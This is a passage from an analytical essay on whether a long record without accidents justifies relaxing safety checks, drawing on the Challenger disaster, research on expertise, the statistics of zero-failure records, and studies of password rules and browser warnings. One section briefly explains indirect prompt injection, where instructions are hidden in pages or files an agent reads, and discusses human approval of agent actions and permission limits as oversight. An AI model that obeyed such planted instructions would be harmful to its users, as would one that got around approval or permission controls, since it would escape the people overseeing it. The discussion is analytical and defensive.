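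The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book, is some evidence that the pattern recurs. Foam from the fuel tank damaged *Columbia*'s wing after NASA had come to accept foam strikes on earlier flights. Hond notes that the investigators' report echoed the findings on *Challenger*. But this was the same organisation flying the same type of spacecraft, so it provides little evidence of how common the pattern is elsewhere.

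### Telling drift from learning beforehand

NASA's engineers were trying to learn, and some of what they learned was true. A later test showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, more than the 0.095 they had first relied on. Anyone who relies on experience needs a way to tell this kind of learning from drift before an accident happens.

One sign is how people respond when a prediction fails. When a shuttle O-ring eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum, NASA and Thiokol blamed the leak check and kept flying. It would have helped if they had agreed in advance which result would ground the shuttle, and had let someone outside the project make the decision. NASA could formally stop launches by imposing a constraint, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

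It also matters whether people measure their margin against the worst they have seen or the worst that could happen. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was wide, because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and the worst loss in a joint between segments had been 0.053 inches, a factor of about two and a half. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that NASA's flight reviews had relied on a much thinner margin, about 5%, between the predicted worst case and the test result. Because Mulloy's margin was based on past losses, it would have looked comfortable for as long as the flights went well.

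It also matters whether anyone knows why the practice works. Vaughan writes that the engineers knew that the boosters worked but not why. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell which conditions their record covered, and 31°F was well outside that record.

The direction of the changes is a weaker sign. Revisions that all save time or money are reason for suspicion, as Rasmussen's model suggests. But raising the leak-check pressure made the procedure stricter and led to more damage. All these signs also come from studying a disaster whose outcome was already known. Testing them would mean applying them to organisations before knowing which ones will fail.

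### From the shuttle to AI agents

In the essay on AI that Willison discussed on his blog in December 2025, the security researcher Rehberger uses Vaughan's term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. His standard is the security principle that a system should not trust output that may be wrong or that an attacker may have influenced. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies let agents take consequential actions anyway, and that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

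Willison, a software developer, had a related worry. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm.

The comparison with *Challenger* fits in that the standard came first and companies relaxed it as things went well. But Rehberger uses the term more broadly than Vaughan does. NASA's engineers investigated each warning and explained it away, while a company can over-rely on a model without investigating anything. Attackers also choose when and where to strike, so a period without attacks may be even weaker evidence of safety than a run of successful flights.

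In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, used the idea of normalization of deviance to argue against relying on people to approve an agent's actions one by one. He had given a talk on the subject in 2017, according to The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. The Next Web reports that he compared the problem to a hospital emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, doing a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one.

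Rehberger objects when companies skip human oversight, while Brandwine thinks one common form of it is unreliable. Amazon instead uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. It also holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for what the agent does. The Next Web adds that none of these controls is foolproof, but the bans and permissions at least don't depend on a tired approver paying attention.

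Brandwine's nurse is closer to a case of automation complacency, which later experiments test directly, than to what Vaughan found at NASA. The difference affects the remedy. Fewer false alarms might restore the nurse's attention, but NASA's engineers were already paying attention. They needed a limit they couldn't change on the basis of their own record.

Both men argue from analogy, and neither gives figures on how often looser supervision of AI agents leads to harm. The shuttle differs from a coding agent in some ways that weaken the warning and others that strengthen it. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from before *Challenger*, and a single failure could kill the crew. A programmer may watch an agent run thousands of commands, and can undo many of its mistakes. But NASA's engineers took the boosters apart after each flight and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch, while a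 programmer whose session ends well seldom has reason to check how close it came to going wrong.

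## What a long record without accidents can teach

A programmer who has skipped the same check for a year without trouble has some evidence that skipping it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often trouble would have shown up by now if the habit were dangerous. The conditional position, that practice counts as evidence only in the right circumstances, rests on this point. Kahneman and Klein (2009) state the position best in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had run experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, and Klein had studied the fire commanders, so they expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they found that they mostly agreed.

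### Where experience makes experts

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition are regular surroundings and a chance to learn from them. Regular surroundings contain valid cues, or signs with a stable relation to what happens next. Learning those cues takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein give little weight to an expert's confidence, because people can't reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill.

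A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is among the strongest cases for basing procedures on what experienced staff do. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and then wrote a training programme for new staff. The nurses had been able to learn because a blood test soon showed whether each hunch was right.

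Other professions offer less to learn from. The psychologist James Shanteau, in *Competence in experts* (1992), traced the difference to the tasks people face. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that stays the same while the expert studies it all favoured expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

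Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals.

Programmers who supervise coding agents probably learn to catch some mistakes better than others. When an agent misunderstands a task, the tests fail or the result looks wrong, often within minutes, and this happens often enough to learn from. A leaked password, however, may be discovered months later or never. An experienced user could therefore be very good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood a task but no better than a beginner at noticing a command that exposes secrets, and someone who observed only the first skill would overrate the second.

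Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and his predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

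Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, restate the idea as a comparison between the setting where someone learns and the setting where they use what they learned. Experience can mislead when the two differ systematically, which can happen if failures go unseen or the cases change without the learner noticing. The paper gives the example of a personnel manager who relies on a hiring test that worked in the past, unaware that the local university has since lowered its admission standards. A programmer is in a similar position after switching to a new model, or after moving from a hobby project to one that holds customers' data. Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic.

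Experience can also make people too careful. Someone who gets a bad result from an option early on may avoid it from then on and never find out whether the result was typical. Researchers call this the "hot stove" effect. A user whose agent deleted a folder in the first week might approve every command by hand for years, and so learn nothing more about the risk of letting the agent run commands without approval.

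### What a thousand clean skips are worth

Suppose a user skips a check 1,000 times and no harm follows. Suppose also that only two hypotheses are in play. On the safer one, harm follows one skip in 100,000, and on the more dangerous one, it follows one skip in 2,000. If each skip carries the same risk *r* independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

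- Safer hypothesis: (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99
- More dangerous hypothesis: (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

A clean record is only about 1.6 times as likely under the safer hypothesis (0.99 / 0.61), so a user who began with even odds should end up about 62% confident in it. The evidence is weak because a clean record is more likely than not under both hypotheses.

Which hypothesis is true can still determine whether the check is worthwhile. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds and would prevent a harm that loses the user four hours of work. If one in 2,000 skips leads to that harm, each skip loses about seven seconds on average, and the user should read the prompts. If one in 100,000 does, the average loss is about a seventh of a second, and reading them wastes time. A thousand skips without harm give the user little evidence about which rate is correct.

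It would take about 6,100 skips without harm to favour the safer hypothesis by 20 to 1. A single accident is far more informative. One harm in 1,000 skips would favour the more dangerous hypothesis by about 31 to 1, which explains why users can reasonably change a habit after one accident, even if they formed it over hundreds of days without any.

This assumes that the user would notice the harm. If the user notices only one harm in ten, the clean record favours the safer hypothesis by just 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

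### The rule of three

Comparing two hypotheses requires someone to pick them first. A statistical rule of thumb avoids this by asking for the highest rate of harm that a clean record leaves reasonably possible. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in a medical paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The derivation is short. Take *n* independent trials with no harm, and look for the rate *r* at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

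- (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05
- Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean skips, the rule gives 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, because at any higher rate, the probability of at least one harm would have been above 95%. After 1,000 clean skips, the limit is one in 333, six times the rate in the more dangerous hypothesis above. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, a user would need 300,000 clean skips, which would take about 12 years at 100 every working day. The space shuttle's 24 flights before *Challenger* were compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 12% per launch.

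Surgeons face the same problem when they try a new technique. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected well-known reports on removing the appendix or gallbladder by keyhole surgery. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. For such injuries, the rule gave upper limits of 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the report. One report had called the keyhole method "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such claims premature or even irresponsible if they rested on a single study.

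One weakness of the rule is that it ignores everything people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, 12 times that of the old one, although nobody had reason to think it was worse. Winkler and colleagues instead start by assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%.

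They also show that a high estimate can be the less cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%. With an estimate based on everything they knew about the test, it was 5.3%. The "conservative" figure overstated how often the test gave false alarms, and so made the disorder look less likely. Someone who supervises a machine could make the same mistake with its warnings.

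This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the clean record stronger evidence. If the low figure for the contrast agent is right, that is mostly because of what radiologists already knew about the old agent. Winkler and colleagues found that even the starting assumptions statisticians use to express ignorance gave upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8% on the same 167 cases. When no failure has happened, much of the estimate comes from what people believed at the start. A programmer who skips prompts for commands that only read public files has a good reason to think them harmless. That reason is better evidence of safety than a year without trouble, which is all a programmer without such a reason has to rely on.

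The number of trials can also be misleading. Someone who has skipped the prompt 1,000 times, 990 of them for the same harmless test command and once each for ten other commands, has learned a lot about the test command but very little about the other ten.

### Pooling the records

The two hypotheses that one user can barely tell apart are easy to separate with many users. If 1,000 people each skip the check 1,000 times, they make a million skips between them:

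| | Harm after 1 skip in 100,000 | Harm after 1 skip in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one user has a clean record | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Users out of 1,000 with a clean record | about 990 | about 607 |
| Total harms among the 1,000 users | about 10 | about 500 |

Where 10 harms are expected, chance might produce five or 17, but not 500. A shared incident record can therefore settle questions that no single user's experience can. For example, the British regulator has a figure for the added risk of continuing an unstable approach. A captain could fly for a whole career without being able to work it out from their own landings.

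However, a pool can mislead if people don't report all the harms. If the rate is really one in 2,000 but people report only 2% of the harms, the pool will contain about ten reports, the same number that full reporting would produce on the safer hypothesis. Estimating the rate also requires a count of the skips, since ten incidents in a million skips is a much lower rate than ten in 10,000. With coding agents, different parties often hold these two pieces of information. The company that makes the agent can count skipped prompts in its logs, while the user is the one who discovers that a file is missing.

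The average can also hide differences between users. A low overall accident rate might come from careful people who skip only trivial checks, in which case it would poorly predict what happens when a beginner skips every check. To be useful, pooled records would have to include the kind of action each person let through.

### How people respond to rare events

So far we have assumed that the user is an ideal reasoner who infers exactly what the record supports. Experiments suggest that real people find a record without accidents more reassuring than they should.

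Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options with different chances of winning or losing points, worth two cents each. Half read a description of the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

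One of the six problems resembles a decision about a safety measure. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

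Part of the explanation is that students stopped looking early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. This matters for people with long experience too, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the latest things they saw, however long their record is.

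Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect is due to sampling error. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, write that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error in 2006. Barron and Ursino themselves argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. If Fox and Hadar are right, giving users the pooled figures should fix most of the problem. There is some reason to doubt this, because Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, report underweighting even when people repeatedly receive summaries. A pooled record may therefore be more useful to whoever writes the rule than to a user deciding whether to read the next prompt.

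Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron (2006) found something similar outside the laboratory when they studied car radios in Israel. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars there chose a more expensive radio with a detachable front panel, which they could take with them to deter thieves. After two weeks, most had stopped detaching it.

They may have been right to stop, if thefts were rare enough that carrying the panel around wasn't worth the trouble. But they couldn't have learned that from 14 days without a theft, which are compatible with a daily risk of almost one in five. By then they had learned how annoying the panel was, much as users of coding agents learn how annoying approval prompts are.

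Experience doesn't always lead people to protect themselves less. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), participants ran a simulated computer system for 20 periods of 10 trials each. They could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. Participants who heard about automatic updates made fewer updates by hand, but experience eliminated this effect.

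### Near misses

A near miss is when only chance prevents harm, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder on a machine that happens to have a fresh backup. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they could provide much of the evidence that a clean record lacks. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every harm. A user who skips the check 1,000 times would then expect about one near miss under the safer hypothesis and about 50 under the more dangerous one. A user who counted near misses could tell the two hypotheses apart from their own record alone.

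In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations and managers evaluate near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss received ratings similar to those of the successful manager and clearly different from those of the one who failed, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

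In a later experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to take a risk. All of them saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. The participants who received it chose the riskier option more often.

A system that has come through several near misses unharmed may be tougher than anyone thought, but that depends on why it survived. Recovering from a backup that the team tests every week is good evidence about the next time, while recovering from one that someone happened to make that morning is no evidence at all. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and they worry that near misses lower the first without lowering the second. As with the shuttle's O-rings, recording near misses doesn't help much if people take them as reassurance.

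### Learning from colleagues

Defenders of expert practice can reply that experts rely on more than one person's record. Programmers read about each other's disasters, ask senior colleagues what to worry about and pick up habits from people who have seen more. Kahneman and Klein say something like this about fire commanders, who learn from years of talking about fires as well as fighting them. If a habit reflects the experience of thousands of people, the calculation for a single user understates the evidence behind it.

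This reply is right about some communities. How far it applies depends on what the members share with each other and whether each of them has added any evidence.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that agreement can be very strong evidence. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent. A majority of three people is then right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each person's chance of being right is below 50%, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong than that of a smaller one.

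The benefit disappears when people copy one another. In the early 1990s, economists including Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described "information cascades", in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what they have seen others do. For example, programmers might decide one after another whether a check is safe to skip. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and can see what earlier programmers chose, but not why. The first follows her own evidence. The second does the same, even if it conflicts with the first one's choice, because the two pieces of evidence then cancel out. If both decide to skip the check, the third should skip it too, even if his own evidence is against it, because it is one piece against two, and everyone after him is in the same position.

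The first two people are both right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Otherwise they split, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. It stays at 31% whether ten people follow or 10,000, while a majority of 101 people judging independently would be wrong about 2% of the time. People in the cascade go wrong because they don't know each other's reasons, not because they are lazy, and they would do much better if they told each other what they had seen.

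Independence isn't enough either. Suppose that 1,000 users never talk to each other, and that each calls the check safe to skip if 1,000 skips have done them no harm. If the true rate of harm is one in 100,000 skips, about 990 users will call it safe. If the rate is one in 2,000, about 607 will, so the majority says "safe" in both cases. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help, because it requires each user to be right more than half the time, and at the higher rate each has only a 39% chance of being right. Asking the same users whether they have ever been harmed would distinguish the two cases, since about ten would say yes in the first and about 393 in the second.

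A survey that records only habits therefore misses most of what a community knows. Knowing that most experienced users let an agent run without approval prompts is much less useful than knowing how many of them have lost data that way. How they came to the habit also matters. Teams at different companies that adopted it independently, while tracking what went wrong, each provide separate evidence, whereas users who all followed the same popular guide or kept the same default setting may together provide only one piece.

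Kahneman and Klein accept agreement among colleagues as a way to identify experts only if there is also evidence that the agreement reflects objective success. Firefighters can meet that condition because, when they say a fire would have spread less under another captain, they have seen how far it spread. Programmers rarely see any result of each other's sessions except the finished code.

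## Security: whether users bear the cost of the failures they risk

Even a user who knew exactly how often a skipped check leads to harm might be a poor guide to what a rule should require, because the harm may fall on someone else. A programmer who leaks a customer database loses some time and perhaps a job, while the customers may lose their savings. Computer security has had this problem for decades. Users have dodged password rules and clicked through warnings, and researchers still disagree about when they were careless and when they were right.

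### When a check is worth making

On average, a check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the check stops), *L* is the loss when a harmful action goes through, and *c* is the burden of checking, mostly time and attention.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful one destroys $5,000 worth of the user's work, and checking takes 25 cents' worth of time. Whether to check then depends on how well the user does it and whose losses count:

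| | Catch rate | Loss | Loss prevented per check | Worth 25 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user, own losses only | 0.9 | $5,000 | $0.45 | Yes |
| Inattentive user, own losses only | 0.1 | $5,000 | $0.05 | No |
| Inattentive user, everyone's losses | 0.1 | $50,000 | $0.50 | Yes |

Checking is worthwhile for an attentive user but not for one who barely looks any more, because that user's check now prevents only five cents of loss. The action is equally dangerous in both cases, so when experienced users drop a check, it may be only because they have become bad at it. Making the check easier to do well might then be better than dropping it.

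In the last row, the action could also expose other people's data, which adds $45,000 to the loss. The user's own costs and losses haven't changed, so the user still has no selfish reason to check. But when everyone's losses are counted, even a check that catches one hazard in ten is now worth making. Restoring the catch rate to 0.9 would be worth much more, since each check would then prevent $4.50 of loss instead of 50 cents.

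The rule is crude but good enough for interpreting users' habits. It treats a $5,000 loss as exactly 5,000 times as bad as a $1 loss, although the larger one could ruin somebody. It also treats each check as separate, even though one check may use up attention the next one needs. A user who skips a check behaves as if *p* × *d* × *L* were smaller than *c*, where *p* and *d* are the user's beliefs and *L* is only the part of the loss the user expects to bear. The habit therefore reflects the user's own costs and beliefs, which may be quite different from society's.

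In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson wrote that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. A whole trade can similarly underinvest in protection if its customers bear the losses, which is one reason for courts not to treat custom as conclusive.

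### Why watching more doesn't settle it

A company might hope to get around this by logging what users do in thousands of different situations, then using the logs to work out what users care about and where they make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from what they do. They model a person as two parts. The *reward function* scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants. The *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to guess both parts.

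Their first result has a one-line proof. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants, so the behaviour is compatible with every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any set of wants.

The logs of a user who always skips a certain check would be identical under three different explanations. She may care little about losing her files and be choosing sensibly, or she may care a great deal and not be paying attention. She might even want to waste as much time as possible but be so bad at getting what she wants that she reliably does the opposite.

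The last explanation is silly, but the paper's main result is that the obvious way to exclude it, preferring simple explanations, doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so the silly explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.

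Anyone who treats expert practice as correct by definition has in effect adopted that last explanation, which fits bad habits as well as good ones.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure simplicity. Part of the result is that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is more complex than the useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. They also point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. They say this is possible because people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most of us would assume that the user doesn't want to lose her files.

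Investigators don't have to infer what oversight should be from users' behaviour alone. They can also find out who is harmed by a failure, count how often failures happen, and plant hazards to measure how often users catch them. They have to collect this evidence separately, because longer logs of the same behaviour won't contain it.

### Forced password changes

Users were largely right about forced password changes. For decades, many employers and universities made people change their passwords every month or every few months. The rule made sense when computers were slow, because cracking a stolen password could take months, and the user would have changed it by then. Regular changes would also eventually lock out an unnoticed intruder.

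People got around rules requiring new passwords by changing their old ones as little as possible. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse reported on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords. Half of those who answered the questionnaire linked their passwords through some common element, and many people went from "name1" to "name2" to "name3". Adams and Sasse thought much of the blame lay with security departments, whose rules took little account of what people can remember, though a department could easily put the behavior down to laziness.

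Eleven years later, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how much protection password expiration still gave. They used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university and assumed that an attacker already knew a user's old password and wanted the new one. Their program tried small changes to the old password, such as capitalising a letter, doubling a symbol or turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", and made the most productive guesses early.

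If the attacker could test unlimited guesses on their own computer, the program found the new password for 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds per account on average. If the attacker had to guess on the live login page, it found the new password for 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had made this kind of change before, the program found 63% of new passwords when guesses were unlimited.

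In the terms of the checking rule, these results imply that a password change has a catch rate of at most 0.59 against unlimited guessing and 0.83 against a few online guesses. These rates are lower than security departments had supposed, but they aren't negligible. One could still defend the rule on these figures alone.

Requiring users to change their passwords regularly isn't worth the effort. Herley (2009) points out in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that changing a password helps only if the attacker waits weeks before using the old one. It doesn't stop a thief who empties the account on the first day. Any particular change is therefore very unlikely to stop an attack, yet every user has to make one several times a year. The rule may also have made passwords worse, since Adams and Sasse found that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose very simple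 ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether the passwords were weaker, because they had no comparable system without forced changes.

*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed research that questioned mandatory periodic password changes, along with the bans on reusing passwords and writing them down. The official standard soon changed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B, that bind federal agencies and that many companies copy. The 2017 edition said that organisations *should not* require periodic password changes, and the 2025 revision strengthened this to *shall not*. Both editions still require a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password, since the chance of harm is then high enough to justify the trouble.

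Users knew how much effort the rule took, and they were right that it was too much, but nothing suggests that they knew how quickly thieves use stolen passwords. Their workaround was also part of the reason the rule failed, since an attacker couldn't have guessed a new password from the old one if users had chosen it at random. Their behaviour gave the rule-writers a strong hint that something was wrong, but identifying the problem took a study of real passwords and some thought about how attackers behave.

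### Whether ignoring advice is rational

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the general case for trusting users, arguing that their rejection of most security advice is "entirely rational from an economic perspective". He holds that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is less than the harm from an attack multiplied by the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim. This test is equivalent to the checking rule, because that reduction is the chance of an attack times the share of attacks that the advice stops.

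Herley's best example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. Experts told users to inspect web addresses carefully. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and supposed that each victim lost ten hours sorting it out, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. If inspecting addresses took a minute a day, each user would spend 365 minutes a year on it. Even if the advice prevented all phishing, following it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved.

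Herley also argues that users have little to gain because banks absorb nearly all the losses. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days of discovering it. The limit applied even if the customer had written the PIN on the card.

Of these arguments, only the comparison of total costs is a good reason to drop the advice. If the advice costs people more than phishing does, people are better off overall without it. If users ignore it merely because the bank will refund them, their behaviour makes sense for them, but the bank still bears the loss and might reasonably want them to be more careful than they would choose to be.

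For phishing, Herley's argument holds even when the comparison includes losses that users don't bear. He put direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, whoever bore them, or 33 cents for each adult online. That figure excludes indirect costs, such as calls to the bank, which he thinks are larger. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the total would be $48 million. But even if the full cost of phishing were ten times the direct losses, it would justify less than five seconds of each user's time a day, valued at the minimum wage of the period. Users were therefore right to refuse advice that took a minute a day, though the same figures don't justify refusing advice that takes a few seconds a month.

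His broader claim that users understand the risks better than experts do is harder to accept. He says that nobody knows how many accounts attackers break into because of weak or reused passwords, so users don't know either. His evidence that they have judged the risk correctly is that most of them ignore the advice "without apparent ill effect", but that record can look much the same whether the risk is tiny or fairly serious.

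The losses Herley counts also occurred while many people were taking some precautions. If everyone stopped, criminals might find new attacks worthwhile and losses could rise. Browser warnings show how this can happen.

### Clicking through browser warnings

A web browser may show a full-page warning when a site looks dangerous. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings are for sites that impersonate others. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the right site, either because someone is intercepting the connection or, much more often, because of a configuration error.

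Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore these warnings. In normal use, people clicked through only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 9% of its phishing warnings, and through 23% and 18% of Chrome's. They clicked through certificate warnings more often, at 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

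The study also compared groups that seemed likely to be more technical, namely people who used the Linux operating system and people who ran "nightly" test versions of the browser, which change every day. Their click-through rates were higher for some warnings:

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
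| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |

It would be a mistake to infer from experts' behavior that the malware and phishing warnings were too cautious. The list behind these warnings had so few false alarms that Akhawe and Felt put the ideal click-through rate close to zero. Linux users had some reason to worry less about malware, because little of it targets Linux. But Linux doesn't protect anyone against typing a password into a fake bank page, and Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings almost four times as often as Windows users did.

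Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical people may feel more confident in their computers' security, be more curious, or find warnings patronising. The numbers don't prove that these users were overconfident, though it looks that way. A phishing page is harmless to a visitor who types nothing, and the study didn't record what people did after the click. It also assumed, without testing, that these groups were more skilled. The pattern isn't consistent either, since Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's malware warnings.

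The case for clicking through is much stronger for certificate warnings. Herley wrote in 2009 that he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and that nearly all of them were false alarms. If so, people who clicked through were almost always right to do so.

But he also explains why phishing sites rarely trigger certificate warnings. Attackers could use a faulty certificate, but they would rather have none than risk alarming their victims. The danger the warnings signal is therefore low partly because the warnings exist. If everybody learned to ignore them, intercepting connections would become more profitable, and ignoring the warnings would stop being safe. Users couldn't have learned this from experience, because the warnings were deterring attackers the whole time.

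### Habituation

People may also click through because they have stopped noticing the warning. Chrome's data fit this explanation. The most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. They clicked through 57% of the warnings for expired certificates, which were much rarer. People also decided faster on the common error. Of those who clicked through any certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds.

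These figures can't distinguish fatigue from learning. People may have quickly dismissed the most common error because they had seen it many times on sites they knew to be harmless.

Anthony Vance and colleagues came closer to separating them in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In one experiment, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell much less if the warning's appearance kept changing. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but those whose warnings changed in appearance continued to heed them at a much higher rate.

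A new colour or layout gives no information about how dangerous an app is, so changing the look shouldn't have made much difference if people had stopped heeding the warnings because they had learned that the apps were safe. It did make a difference, which suggests that a good part of the decline was due to lost attention. The test isn't perfect, because some people may have taken a new design for a new kind of warning, but it is much better than inferring the reason from the clicks. Designers of approval prompts for AI agents could run the same test.

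### How the warnings changed

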